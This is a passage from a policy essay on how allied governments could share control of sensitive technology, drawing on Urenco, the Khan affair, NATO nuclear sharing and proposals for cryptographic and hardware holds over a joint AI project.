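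The need to detect violations is a stronger reason to prefer agreed controls, at least for servicing. A lithography machine is hard to hide, but an engineer can help a Chinese factory over a video call. Dutch or Japanese officials with access to company records are best able to notice this. Japan had a vote in CoCom, yet its trade ministry accepted a company's denial in 1986, so having a say in the controls does not guarantee careful enforcement. But a government has even less reason to look closely if it thinks it is enforcing another country's commercial policy.

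Compensation and a vote also make up for each other's weaknesses. An ally with compensation but no vote would have to worry that Washington will widen the list after the payment is fixed, or resume selling American chips. A veto over additions would deal with the risk of a wider list. Preventing renewed American sales would require something closer to CoCom's rule on exceptions, with allies able to block sensitive sales by the United States as well as their own. Such a rule would have applied to Nvidia's chips, which is probably why an American administration would be reluctant to offer it.

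## Sharing secrets among members without spreading them

To use a veto over chip exports sensibly, an ally would need to know what the chips can do. Members voting on a technology they can't inspect have to take the leading state's word about how dangerous it is and who could safely have it. But every government that learns how the technology works might lose the secret to a spy or start a programme of its own. Fear of spies was one reason Congress cut off nuclear exchange with Britain in 1946.

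Later regimes have tried to separate different kinds of access. For instance, a state may run a machine without learning how to build it, or test a system without keeping a copy.

### The Treaty of Almelo

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and most power reactors need 3 to 6 percent. A gas centrifuge raises the proportion by spinning uranium gas very fast in a cylinder. More spinning can raise it enough for a bomb, so a state that can build centrifuges to make reactor fuel has much of what it needs to make weapons material.

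Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands were each developing centrifuges in the 1960s. In March 1970 they agreed at Almelo to combine their work in the enterprise that became Urenco. The treaty, printed in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), gave each country the right to an equal stake. It also made rival programmes difficult, because none of the three could exploit centrifuges commercially outside the partnership. A government that wanted to start new commercial research had to offer it to the joint enterprise first, and could go ahead alone only if the enterprise had not accepted within four months.

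A Joint Committee with one representative from each government supervises the work and makes every decision unanimously. It decides on exports of equipment, licences for use abroad, and any transfer of the technology outside the three countries, so each government can block a centrifuge sale to a fourth country. It also settles questions about secrecy, and the companies must carry out its directives.

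Each government, not the committee, protects the secrets under its own security rules, which must meet an agreed minimum standard, and names an agency to enforce them. A government may not lower the classification of a partner's secret document without that partner's consent. Visitors to restricted areas need clearance from their own state and written accreditation, sent in advance, that sets out what they may see. If someone loses or leaks a jointly produced secret, the committee must be told without delay. But only the government on whose territory the leak occurred may investigate and prosecute.

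The treaty also lets any member leave after ten years, on a year's notice. Because a departing member keeps its knowledge, its duties of secrecy continue until the governments agree on something to replace them.

The partnership did well commercially. By the end of 2012 Urenco had nearly 30 percent of the world enrichment market, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2013), and a plant in each of the three countries.

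### How Khan got the designs

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined FDO, a subcontractor of Urenco's Dutch partner, in May 1972. According to a Carnegie Endowment chronology (2005), he visited the Almelo plant within a week. He had no official clearance, but his employers consented to this visit and many more.

*Part 1* (2021), a summary of one British government file on the affair, describes what followed. Khan spent 16 days translating details of the German centrifuge that Almelo was to produce. He took documents home, where his wife helped translate them, and asked colleagues to photograph drawings. People saw him in the production area with a writing pad. FDO took him off centrifuge work in 1975, and he returned to Pakistan at the end of that year, but he kept writing to Urenco staff and contractors for more information. The partners did not realise how much he had taken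 until 1979. Pakistan used the designs to build its enrichment programme, and the technology later reached Iran and North Korea, as Burr notes in *The United States and Gas Centrifuge Technology*. According to the Nuclear Museum, a Dutch court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison, but an appeal court overturned the sentence.

The joint rules required the committee's approval before a national of a fourth country could work on the project, so Khan should have been caught early. But a Dutch security officer never told the committee about him, and was later forced to retire. As a result, the British and German governments never had a chance to use their veto over Khan's access.

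The British file puts almost all the blame on Dutch security. It is a biased source, since Britain had an interest in blaming the Dutch, and it is inconsistent about whether Khan was cleared for secret documents or only for the lowest grade. It also reports no grounds for suspicion before 1975, but according to the Carnegie chronology, Dutch intelligence was watching him soon after he started work. If the chronology is right, the Dutch had a warning and did not act on it for years.

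The treaty's rule on investigations slowed the aftermath. In late October 1979 the British government told Parliament that the Joint Committee had still not received the Dutch report on Khan (Hansard, 1979). The committee had agreed to monitor the security rules more closely and to have national authorities report to it regularly. In December the MP Tam Dalyell asked for a joint British and German inquiry into why the Dutch had not informed their partners of the breaches. Margaret Thatcher refused, saying she had already raised her concern with the Dutch prime minister (Hansard, 1979). The Dutch government took 26 years to publish the original investigation, the Bos working group's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)* (2005).

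The Khan affair is only partly an argument against multinational ownership, though it is often cited as one. A purely Dutch programme could have hired the same subcontractor, which could have hired Khan, and he would have seen the Dutch designs. National projects also leak, as when Theodore Hall, an American physicist at Los Alamos, passed bomb secrets to the Soviet Union. But because the partners had pooled their work, the German design also reached the Dutch subcontractor, and through it Khan, so a lapse in one country exposed another's secrets.

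The case shows that common rules protect secrets only as well as the member that applies them worst, and that the other members need a way to check. The committee could have called for reports from the Dutch agency at any time. Unannounced visits by a joint inspectorate might have worked better, because they would not have depended on a Dutch official noticing the problem and choosing to report it. A single case is not enough to show whether joint projects leak more often than national ones.

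### Centrifuges the host may not open

When Urenco's centrifuge technology spread to France and the United States, the partners did not share how to make the machines. The National Academies' *International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Centers* describes centrifuges that arrive in "black boxes". The host gets the enriched uranium, while the manufacturer's staff handle the parts that would reveal how the centrifuges are made.

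France accepted this because it needed a new enrichment plant quickly. Its old one used gaseous diffusion, which pushes uranium gas through membranes and takes 50 times as much energy as centrifuges. Three of the four reactors on the site ran only to power it. *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des Affaires étrangères* (Pintat, 2005), a report to the French Senate, explains that France had never had centrifuge technology and that experts had judged its laser process unready in 2000. The French company Areva therefore bought half of Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), the Urenco subsidiary that designs and makes the centrifuges. Areva planned to spend about €3 billion on the new plant, over half of it on ETC's machines.

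Areva owned half of ETC, but under the 2005 Treaty of Cardiff, holding shares in the company gives no access to classified information (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology*, 2007). Areva received a licence to use the technology, and ETC remained the technology's only owner. Because Areva and Urenco still competed to sell enrichment, the European Commission also required them to prevent commercially sensitive information from passing between them through ETC (Urenco, *Annual Report 2022*).

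The Cardiff treaty gave France a vote on a committee of four governments that decides unanimously. France can therefore block transfers of ETC's technology outside the four countries, changes in who controls the company, and proposed factory sites, even though France's own company may not examine the technology. In return, France promised to make no weapons-grade uranium with the machines and to keep the plant under international inspection. France can judge whether a proposed customer is trustworthy without knowing how the rotor is made, but it would have to rely on its partners if the governments disagreed about how easily that customer could copy the machine.

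The United States accepted a similar arrangement. Its nuclear regulator licensed a Urenco plant at Eunice, New Mexico, in June 2006, according to the NRC's *Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Facility Licensing*. A 2011 agreement covers any further American plants that use ETC machines. Its text, in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Establishment, Construction and Operation of Uranium Enrichment Installations using Gas Centrifuge Technology* (2012), allows some exceptions to the black-box arrangement. Classified information goes first to the American regulator, which needs to know about a plant to license it, and cleared individuals may see it with official approval.

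The 2011 agreement also protects American secrets from the Europeans. A centrifuge running in the United States produces data that American law may classify, so the companies must first describe the range of results they expect, based on their experience elsewhere. An American citizen checks the plant's data against that range before any of it goes to Europe. If the data contains something new, the manufacturer may be unable to see how its own machine behaved.

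| State | Role in enrichment | Knows how the machines are made | Say over who else gets the technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, Germany, the Netherlands | Own or host Urenco plants | Yes | Each has a veto |
| France | Runs a plant with ETC machines | No | Veto over ETC's transfers |
| United States | Hosts a plant with sealed machines | Only what regulation requires | No seat on either committee |
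| Foreign partners in Eurodif | Part-own the old French plant and buy its services | No | A seat on the company's board |

The last row shows the risk of ownership without knowledge or physical control. Iran became a part-owner of Eurodif in the 1970s, but according to the National Academies, its stake has not allowed it to use the plant's services. Other governments had good reasons to refuse Iran, but a state considering a similar deal would still notice that its shares might be worth little in a serious dispute.

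Sealed supply reduces the risk of leaks but does not remove it. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each state that knows the design has a 2 percent chance of a serious leak in any year. Five such states would have a 9.6 percent chance of at least one leak. If only three know the design and the other two run sealed machines, with a 0.5 percent chance each, the total chance falls to 6.8 percent, with most of the remaining risk coming from the three that know the design.

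Sealed supply is now the international norm for new customers. In its *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023), the Nuclear Suppliers Group asks governments to supply established enrichment technology only under conditions that prevent the recipient from replicating it. Partners in a joint enterprise may still agree to share the technology, so they can follow the Urenco model.

### AUKUS and the excluded list

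AUKUS, the 2021 security pact between Australia, Britain and the United States, tries to let secrets move freely within a trusted group rather than keeping them in sealed boxes. Its best-known project is a fleet of nuclear-powered submarines for Australia, but the three countries also plan to develop undersea drones, hypersonic missiles and other advanced systems together. American arms-export rules hindered this sharing, because even a technical drawing for a close ally could need a licence.

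Since 1 September 2024, an American exemption has let approved firms and agencies in Australia, Britain and the United States exchange many military goods and much technical data without individual licences. The US government first had to certify that the other two countries had export controls comparable to its own. Australia passed a law making it an offence to give certain controlled technology to many foreign nationals, even inside Australia. The exemption therefore depended partly on tighter controls on sharing outside the group, which may make it harder for Australian researchers to work with people from other countries.

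The United States still requires licences for a list of excluded technologies, including much long-range missile technology, naval nuclear propulsion, some countermeasures and some software source code. A separate agreement covers the submarines' reactors. American officials decide what is on the list, so Britain and Australia can ask for changes but have no vote.

The Australian government expected the exemption to cover more than 70 percent of the American defence exports to Australia that fall under the arms rules. It is hard to tell from the public evidence of 2025 and 2026 whether transfers have become faster, because a transfer under the exemption needs no application and so has no processing time to compare with the old one. Approved firms almost certainly save some weeks on routine parts, but a project may still have to wait for any item on the excluded list. American law sets targets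 of 30 days for licences that support agreements between the governments and 45 days for most others. Industry groups have complained that the excluded list overlaps with the advanced technologies that AUKUS was supposed to speed up. The exemption therefore probably saves the most time on older equipment and the least on the newest.

### Flying the F-35 without its source code

Britain had paid more than any other ally for a place in the F-35 programme, but this did not determine what it could do with the aircraft's software. British ministers wanted to operate, repair and upgrade their jets without asking Washington, and in March 2006 Lord Drayson, the minister for defence procurement, told American senators that Britain could not buy the F-35 without the technology to do that work. In May Tony Blair and George W. Bush announced that Britain would have what they called operational sovereignty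 over its aircraft, and in December Drayson signed Britain up to the next phase of the programme.

Britain got the ability to write its own mission data, the files the aircraft uses to recognise a hostile radar, for example. It does this work with Australia and Canada in a laboratory on an American air base in Florida. It did not get the source code, and an American official in the programme told Reuters in 2009 that no partner would.

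This gives Britain considerable day-to-day independence. It can send its F-35s on a mission without American approval and update their data on enemy defences. But it can't add a new weapon to the software by itself. Britain's National Audit Office reported in 2025 that two missiles the country wants on its F-35s, Meteor and Spear 3, would not be ready until the early 2030s. It attributed the delay partly to the low priority the international programme had given Meteor. With the source code, Britain could have set its own priorities, though the missiles might still have been late.

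The dispute also suggests that an ally should ask for the access it needs to make its decisions. Britain needed to adapt the aircraft to new threats quickly, and the laboratory largely allows it to do so. The full source code would have helped more with upgrades, but American officials would have had to trust every recipient to protect it.

### What allies can inspect in frontier AI

Britain probably has the best access of any ally to unreleased American AI models. Its AI Security Institute, a government body that employs its own researchers, tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 with its American counterpart before their release in late 2024. In 2025 OpenAI gave the institute deeper access, including versions of its models with some protections removed and unpublished details of its safeguards. OpenAI said that year the British testers had sent it more than a dozen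 reports of weaknesses.

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In the British institute's tests, it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in three of ten attempts. European Union officials were still asking Anthropic for access after Britain published its results. Europe's banks and power grids faced the same possible attacks, but the officials had to judge the danger largely from what Anthropic and the British chose to publish.

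Britain's position depends on expertise and voluntary agreements with the companies, so other allies would struggle to copy it quickly, and the companies or the American government could easily end it. As worded, the American order of June 2026 that cut off foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models would have covered the institute's British staff unless officials made an exception.

The institutes also work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. Its ten founding members include the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. The network compares testing methods and runs joint exercises. The first exercise used Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone could download, so the members learned to test together without sharing secrets. Membership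 does not give a government the right to see an unreleased model.

The differences between testing a model, using it and holding its weights matter a great deal for an ally's influence.

| Access | What the ally can do | Who can end it | Say over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Measure dangerous abilities and report flaws, usually for a limited time | The company or the American government | Can warn, but not block |
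| Use | Give the model tasks on computers that someone else controls | The company or the American government | None |
| Weights | Run, study and alter a copy indefinitely | Nobody, once the ally has its own copy | Can release its copy, but can't stop the original |

Model weights are the closest equivalent to Khan's centrifuge drawings. Pakistan needed years of engineering to turn the drawings into working machines, but a thief with the weights and enough chips can run the model almost at once. No allied government is publicly known to hold the weights of a leading closed American model.

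Testing carries much less risk of spreading the technology, but testers with only a few days may miss an ability that users discover later. Testers also usually can't verify that the model a company releases is the one they examined, and they can't easily see how the company uses a model internally before releasing it.

None of the three kinds of access gives an ally the right to stop a release, which has to come from an agreement or a law. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has let the Commission demand access to a general-purpose model for evaluation and require a company to restrict or withdraw it from the European market, with fines for refusal. The Commission can have more formal power over a release in Europe than the British institute, even when the institute knows more about the model. It has no comparable power over what an American company releases in the United States.

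France's place in the centrifuge company suggests another possibility, in which an ally would have the right to test models and a vote on their release. This would require the United States to accept a binding limit on its own companies, but the ally would not need to hold the weights, which is the form of access Washington has most reason to refuse.

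## Keys, custody and other holds on the strongest member

If an ally had a vote on the release of American AI models, that vote would be most secure while the United States still needed the ally's chips, money or engineers. Once the United States no longer needed them, the ally could only hope that Washington would keep honoring the vote. This is a commitment problem, in which one side may later lose its reason to keep a promise that suited both at the start.

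Suppose allied contributions to a joint project are worth 60 to the leading state, and it values the control it gives up in return at 40. The bargain leaves it 20 better off. But once the project is finished, it already has the 60 and can gain another 40 by taking back control. If it would lose only 25 from the quarrel with its allies, it comes out 15 ahead by breaking its promise. Allies who expect this won't contribute, and the leading state then misses out on the 20 it would have gained by keeping the bargain. It would be better off if breaking the promise meant losing at least 15 more, so it can have its own reasons for giving allies a hold over it.

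### Why a strong state might limit itself

Ikenberry (2000), in *After Victory*, asks why states that have just won a major war accept such limits. A winner can dominate weaker states, abandon them, or try to turn its temporary advantage into a lasting order. A lasting order is possible only if weaker states stop fearing domination and abandonment. So the winner joins institutions that restrain it, and in return the weaker states commit to rules it likes. Ikenberry writes that such institutions "limit the returns to power", so a state that loses one dispute does not risk losing everything.

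He thinks the United States did this after 1945 through NATO, the International Monetary Fund and other bodies, although it tried to keep as much freedom of action as it could. In his view, democracies make such promises more believable because other governments can follow their debates and argue with their officials. He also expects a large gap in power to make both sides more willing to reach a deal, since the strong state can offer more and the weak ones have more to fear.

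In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), Kenneth Waltz gives the realist reply that institutions keep their original form only as long as they serve the major interests of the states that created them, or those states think they do. His example is August 1971, when President Nixon stopped exchanging foreign governments' dollars for gold, although the promise to do so was central to the monetary system the United States had helped design.

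The record in earlier cases is mixed. Washington got rid of Britain's veto over the atomic bomb once Congress knew of it, but it gave up its majority in Intelsat when it could have refused. One weakness of Waltz's account is that almost any behaviour fits it if states can badly misjudge their interests. He had expected NATO to fade away after the Cold War, and when it expanded instead, he put his mistake down to having underestimated "America's folly".

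Applying Ikenberry's argument to AI raises a different problem. In his account, winners accept limits because they expect to need willing partners later, when their lead has shrunk. A government that expected advanced AI to make its lead permanent would have much less reason to accept limits in return for future goodwill. Its allies might then want a hold that works without goodwill, such as a key.

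### Two keys and an American lock

One of several such holds that NATO tried was the dual key on the 60 Thor missiles that British crews operated in eastern England between 1959 and 1963. The British officer's key started the launch and the American officer's key armed the warhead. Britain's hold was strong because its airmen ran the missiles on British soil, so the Americans could not have fired them without taking over the bases. But the United States had many other weapons that it could fire without a British key.

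Italy and Turkey had a similar arrangement for American Jupiter missiles. In October 1962, to help end the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy secretly promised the Soviet Union that he would remove the missiles from Turkey. He did not tell the Turkish government, whose key allowed it to block a launch but not the missiles' removal.

The United States had less control over its nuclear weapons in Europe than the formal arrangements suggested. In 1960 members of Congress toured NATO bases and saw allied aircraft ready for take-off with American nuclear bombs on board, guarded by a lone American sentry whom the host country's forces could have overpowered. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered electronic locks, later called permissive action links, for the American nuclear weapons in NATO. A warhead with such a lock cannot be armed without a code, and the United States kept the codes.

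These locks protected the leading state against its hosts. Nobody built one that protected the hosts against the leading state.

Britain could have had a second key again in 1983, when American cruise missiles arrived. Most British voters told pollsters they wanted one, and Washington was willing if Britain bought the missiles, at a cost of about £1 billion. Margaret Thatcher's government evidently thought a key wasn't worth that much, and preferred to rely on an older understanding that the use of American bases in Britain would be a joint decision.

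### A fleet with a veto for every member

The Multilateral Force would have gone further, with allies jointly owning and crewing nuclear-armed ships. The United States first offered NATO five submarines with 80 Polaris missiles in December 1960, according to *The Multilateral Force debates* (Kustnetsov, 2004). By 1964 the plan was for 25 surface ships with eight missiles each, according to a press report, *N.A.T.O. May Change Nuclear Policy* (Papers Past). American officials had a political purpose, which was to reassure Europeans, above all West Germans, who might otherwise want their own bomb or join France in building one.

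Control was the difficulty from the beginning. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records a White House meeting in February 1963 at which Kennedy doubted that the force could attract anyone unless the United States gave up its veto, which he saw no justification for doing. He could not see why Europeans should trust one another more than they trusted the Americans. His envoy, Livingston Merchant, suggested requiring unanimity, and Kennedy's instructions to him then included a committee that could fire the missiles only by unanimous vote.

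One reluctant member could therefore have kept the whole fleet from firing, and an ally under attack could not have made its partners fire. West German officials worried that other European countries could veto the use of weapons on German territory. The veto would also have applied to only a small share of NATO's nuclear weapons, because the United States would have kept 95 percent of them outside the force.

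West Germany was still the keenest ally. Walt Rostow, a State Department official, told Kennedy that the Germans wanted "first-class citizenship" more than control. That may have been true then, but it was unlikely to last. In March 1964 the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson reported that Germany would pay 40 percent of the costs, and that its defence minister, Kai-Uwe von Hassel, talked openly of persuading the Americans to give up any special veto once the force existed. Like Intelsat's European members, West Germany was accepting poor terms because it hoped to improve them later.

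From 1964 to late 1965 an American destroyer sailed with sailors from six allied countries making up about half its crew, and this trial of mixed crews went well. Cooperation between governments was harder. Merchant had estimated the cost at $1.8 billion for eight submarines and a little more for surface ships, which Britain thought too much to spend on countering a German threat it did not believe in. Britain proposed a different force built around existing British and American weapons, and talks on that proposal took more than a year. The Soviet Union wanted a non-proliferation treaty that would keep West Germany away from nuclear weapons. France had tolerated German participation until the autumn of 1964, when an agreement looked close, and then threatened to leave NATO and disrupt the Common Market.

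President Johnson dropped his deadline that December. In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 322* (1964), issued on the 17th, he told his officials not to press for a binding agreement. The project lingered for another year or so, mostly in talks with the West German government.

### Consultation without a veto

Johnson's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, offered the allies information instead. In the 1950s American officials had told them little about the nuclear weapons in NATO's own war plans. *A nuclear education*, a history of the change, describes how Washington gradually realised that this ignorance was causing some of the alliance's worst tensions. In December 1966 NATO founded the Nuclear Planning Group, which let allied defence ministers discuss plans and policy regularly. At first it had seven seats, four for the largest participants and three that the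 smaller ones took in turn.

The group gave nobody a veto. In 1969 the allies agreed that, if there was time to consult, they should give particular weight to the views of the countries most directly affected, including those where the weapons would be used or launched. But the nuclear powers kept the power to decide. According to *NATO Nuclear Use Decision-Making During the Cold War*, the allies deliberately left the procedure vague to avoid a quarrel, although the vagueness would almost certainly have caused problems in a war.

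| Arrangement | What an ally could stop | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-key missiles | A launch of the missiles it hosted | Launch them alone, keep them from leaving, or stop the use of other American weapons |
| Coded locks on warheads | Nothing new | Use a warhead without the American code |
| Multilateral Force, as proposed | Any launch from the shared fleet | Make the fleet fire, or stop the use of weapons outside it |
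| Nuclear Planning Group | Nothing | Bind the United States, though it could argue for changes in plans |

Accounts of how satisfied the allies were differ by source. While the committee was still a proposal, von Hassel told the other ministers that Germany did not consider it a substitute for a collective nuclear force, according to a record published by the Office of the Historian. The Greek minister wanted the countries where the weapons would be used to have responsibility matching the nuclear powers' veto. The Turkish minister wanted commanders to be able to use tactical weapons in an emergency without political consultation. In 1966 the State Department's head of intelligence, Thomas Hughes, was still examining in *The Special Committee* whether consultation could satisfy the Europeans. NATO's *Nuclear Planning Group*, an official history for the group's fiftieth anniversary, describes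 it with pride. The best evidence that allies found the group acceptable is probably that it lasted and that no member has seriously tried to revive the shared fleet.

Kustnetsov concludes that most European countries preferred either American or national nuclear forces to a European one. The recent debate about French and British protection has done little to change that. In early 2025 Friedrich Merz, about to become German chancellor, called for talks with Paris and London on nuclear sharing. President Macron was willing to discuss protecting allies but said that the French president would still decide whether to use French weapons. That July, Britain and France agreed to coordinate their nuclear forces and set up a joint steering group, but each kept the decision to use its own weapons. In March 2026 Macron offered several European countries a part in French nuclear exercises and the chance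 to host French nuclear-capable aircraft temporarily, but no share in the decision to use the weapons. Neither government has offered Germany or Poland a second key. A German government that accepted such protection would have roughly the same arrangement it has had with the United States since 1966, but with a protector that has far fewer weapons.

### A secret in nine parts

Proposals for joint control of AI revive the binding hold but reverse the roles within NATO. The ally hosted and crewed the Thor missiles. The United States would probably host the largest AI data centres, so its allies, rather than the United States, would need a lock that still worked after the host took over the site.

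In its plan for a joint AI project, Forethought suggests encrypting the model's weights and giving each of nine founding members a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders agreed. This technique is called threshold sharing. The shared secret is easiest to picture as a short decryption key, because the weights are an enormous file.

A straight line shows how the method works. Suppose the secret is 7, and a line starts at a height of 7 and rises by 3 with each step, so that it reaches 10, 13 and 16 after one, two and three steps. Each of three governments receives one of those three points. Any two of them can draw the line and find its starting height. One government alone learns nothing about the secret, because lines from every possible starting height pass through its point. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the general version in 1979, which uses more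 flexible curves. Six points determine a polynomial of degree five, so a regime that requires six of nine governments to agree gives each of the nine one point on such a curve. Any five governments together still learn nothing about the secret.

Any six of the nine founders could open the lock, which allows 84 possible groups, and any four could block it from opening by refusing. The leading state would need five partners, but six of its eight allies could open the lock without it, which it would probably find unacceptable. A regime could instead divide the key into two halves, give one to the leading state, and share the other among the eight allies so that any five could rebuild it. Opening the lock would still take six governments, and any four allies could still block this by refusing, but the leading state could now also block it alone.

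A threshold is also much less likely than unanimity to fail because a government cannot be reached. If each of the nine has a 90 percent chance of answering within an hour, at least six will answer 99 percent of the time, but all nine will answer only 39 percent of the time. If each has a 70 percent chance, the figures fall to 73 and 4 percent. These figures cover only whether officials answer, and in a political crisis the same four governments might refuse together, which would leave one too few.

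### Signatures on chips

A lock on chips could let allies stop the next model from being trained, whereas locks on weights apply only to a finished model. Belfield describes chips that would begin a large training run only after every party had approved it with a cryptographic signature, which he calls "akin to distributing a veto". *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a more adaptable version in which anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could set the rules.

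In one possible scheme, the operator says how much computing a run needs, and each government that approves signs a licence with its own secret code. The chips check the signatures against matching public codes that the manufacturer built into them. If enough signatures are valid, the chips receive a computing allowance that shrinks as they calculate. When it runs out, they stop until the governments sign again. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) reviews one design that would put thousands of small security circuits on each chip. Ten thousand would take up less than 1 percent of an Nvidia H100. Another design cuts an unlicensed chip to 1 percent of its normal speed.

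The alternative is to put a separate "guarantee processor" beside the AI chip, inside a sealed enclosure that erases its secrets or permanently disables the chip if somebody opens it. This design is easier to protect physically, but a flaw in that one processor could defeat the whole lock.

Requiring allies' signatures would control how much computing the host used more easily than what the host used it for. Allies might approve a training run that the host described as medical research, only for it to produce a model that was also good at cyberattacks. A host might also split a large run into smaller ones that needed no approval.

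### When the host takes over

The hardest test of the off-switches would be the host seizing the data centres. Forethought would give the leaders of all founding members access to the switches so that the United States could not take sole control of the data centres after the project succeeded. But if a switch works by sending a stop signal, the host can disable it by cutting the cable or removing the receiver. A licence that expires is harder to defeat, because the chips stop unless they receive a signal renewing it. However, a broken cable or a cyberattack on the offices that sign the renewals could then also shut down the data centre.

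The number of governments needed to use the switch also matters. If all nine had to agree, the leading state could block its own punishment. If any one of them could use it alone, and each had a 1 percent chance a year of doing so by mistake or to extort something, the site would have almost a 9 percent chance of an unjustified shutdown each year. Requiring three would be a reasonable compromise, although three allies might still be annoyed enough at the same time to misuse it.

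Spreading the data centres across member countries is a cruder safeguard. Forethought proposes putting half of the project's computing in the United States and half elsewhere, so the United States would get only half if it seized the data centres on its soil. But half may be enough to run a model that already exists, and American companies have large data centres outside any such project. The allies could also seize the data centres they hosted.

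Threshold sharing protects a model less than people may expect. A model has to be decrypted before it can run, so splitting the key protects it in storage but not in use. A government planning a seizure would wait until the model was running. Its agents might also have copied the weights during training, before anyone had divided the key. Computing with the parts without ever combining them is possible in principle, but far too slow for large models. Even if the allies kept the weights locked, the host's engineers would still know how they had trained the model and could train it again.

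| Hold | If the host seizes its sites | If the host has a copy | In an emergency | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures for large runs | New runs stop when licences expire, unless the host breaks the chips | The host can use it on chips without the lock | Absent or unwilling signers delay a run | Speculative |
| Shared off-switch | The host may block a signal, less easily an expiring licence | Does not reach the copy | A few holders can stop work the others need | Manual switches possible now, secure chips need research |
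| Dispersed data centres | The host gets only the part on its soil | The copy runs on what the host has | The other sites keep working | Possible now |
| Weights split six of nine | Protects a stored model, not a running one | No help | Four refusals keep the model locked | Sharing the key is possible now, protecting a running model needs research |

Members could reduce the risk of deadlock by signing licences in advance for certain defensive uses, each valid for a few days. A host planning a seizure would then begin just after a renewal, so that it could keep running the locked chips for almost the full length of the licence. A one-day licence would therefore constrain the host more than a one-month licence, but having to renew it every day would be much more of a nuisance.

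### How far the hardware has got

Ansari rates 20 possible mechanisms, and the ones an ally would most want are the least developed. He calls joint cryptographic control of training runs speculative. Nobody has built a prototype or settled who would hold the signing codes, how to choose the signatories, or what the chips should do if a signatory doesn't respond. Off-switches inside chips still need basic research and development. By contrast, inspectors could visit data centres today, and software that checks a chip's rough location by timing its reply to a message is close to ready.

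The three 2025 papers on flexible guarantees are design studies, and according to their overview, several technical problems need to be solved first. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers modifications ranging from software changes to custom hardware. According to Ansari, the designers are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and think strong physical protection could take several years.

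The allies would need physical protection most, since the host could keep the chips for as long as it liked. In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and a security company showed that an attacker with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract secret keys from the protected modes of recent Intel and AMD server processors, and a government could spend much more. Ansari argues that the hardware should aim to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, rather than make it impossible. That is a sensible standard for a treaty whose members can respond to a violation, but it is less useful against a seizure, which the allies would notice anyway.

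Allies would also have to trust whoever made the lock. An American company designs most of the chips, and an ally could not easily tell whether that company had left its own government a way around the lock. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers a jointly developed design, or redundant designs, so that members need not all rely on one maker. It also covers what to do about AI chips without such a lock, a group that currently includes all AI chips.

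In August 2025, after Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible back doors in its chips, the company said that its processors had no kill switches and should not have any, because hackers could exploit them. Nvidia has a commercial reason to oppose kill switches, but the security concern is real.

Ansari cites an estimate that such hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If chip firms started at the beginning of 2027, the locks would be in general use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. An allied government negotiating before then would have to rely on older holds, such as on-site inspectors, data centres on its own territory, or control of something the leading state keeps needing. For example, the Dutch could stop supplying parts and service for ASML's machines. This would take months to have an effect and would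 not recover a stolen model, but the United States could not get round it by seizing a building on its own soil.

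## Designs for a joint AI project among allies

The Dutch can stop supplying parts for ASML's machines without anyone's agreement, but a joint AI project would need one, and several researchers have outlined possible terms. This section describes four designs, none of which any government has adopted. One gives allies votes and a collective veto, one has the United States consult them, one lets them buy shares in American companies, and one makes them members of a treaty that the United States and China would run.

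### Nine founders and their votes

The most detailed design is "Intelsat for AGI", which the philosopher William MacAskill wrote for Forethought in January 2026. The project would hire one or more existing companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do nearly all human work. Its nine founders would be the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries important to chipmaking (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Taiwan could join only later, because making it a founder might keep China out. France would not be a founder either, although the European Union could buy in.

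Each member's votes would be proportional to its share of the ownership. The United States would have 52 percent and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. Later members could buy another 23 percent in stages. The last 10 percent would go to all countries that have not trained frontier models without permission or attacked a member, with half split equally among them and half by population.

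The United States would hold at least 52 percent of the votes, so it could make most decisions alone, since they would need only a simple majority. A major decision would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States could therefore veto any major decision. Any four of the nine founders could also block one, because the rule requires six in favour and only five would remain. The eight allies form two groups of four, the other Five Eyes countries and the chip countries. Either group could block a major decision by itself, so the United States would always need at least one ally from each to pass one.

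The founders' count gives each country equal weight, however much it pays. If the eight allies divided their 15 percent in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would own about 0.2 percent. A seat on the project's board requires more than 1 percent of the investment, so New Zealand would not get one, but its agreement would still count as much as Japan's.

### Shares that carry no votes

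Companies could buy some of the 23 percent, but only countries could vote, so any purchase by a company would raise the American share of the votes above the American share of the equity. If companies bought the whole 23 percent, only the other 77 percent of the equity would carry votes. The United States, with 52 percent of the equity, would then hold 67.5 percent of the votes, just over two thirds, and the founders' count would be the only remaining check on it.

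The plan leaves open whether the reserved 10 percent would carry votes. If it didn't, the American share of the vote would be even higher. Countries outside the project would presumably have nobody on the board to vote for them. If every country qualified, even India would receive only about 0.9 percent from the reserve, less than a board seat requires.

| Who owns the 23 percent | American share of votes if the reserved 10 percent votes | American share if it does not |
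|---|---|---|
| Governments | 52.0% | 57.8% |
| Companies, or nobody yet | 67.5% | 77.6% |

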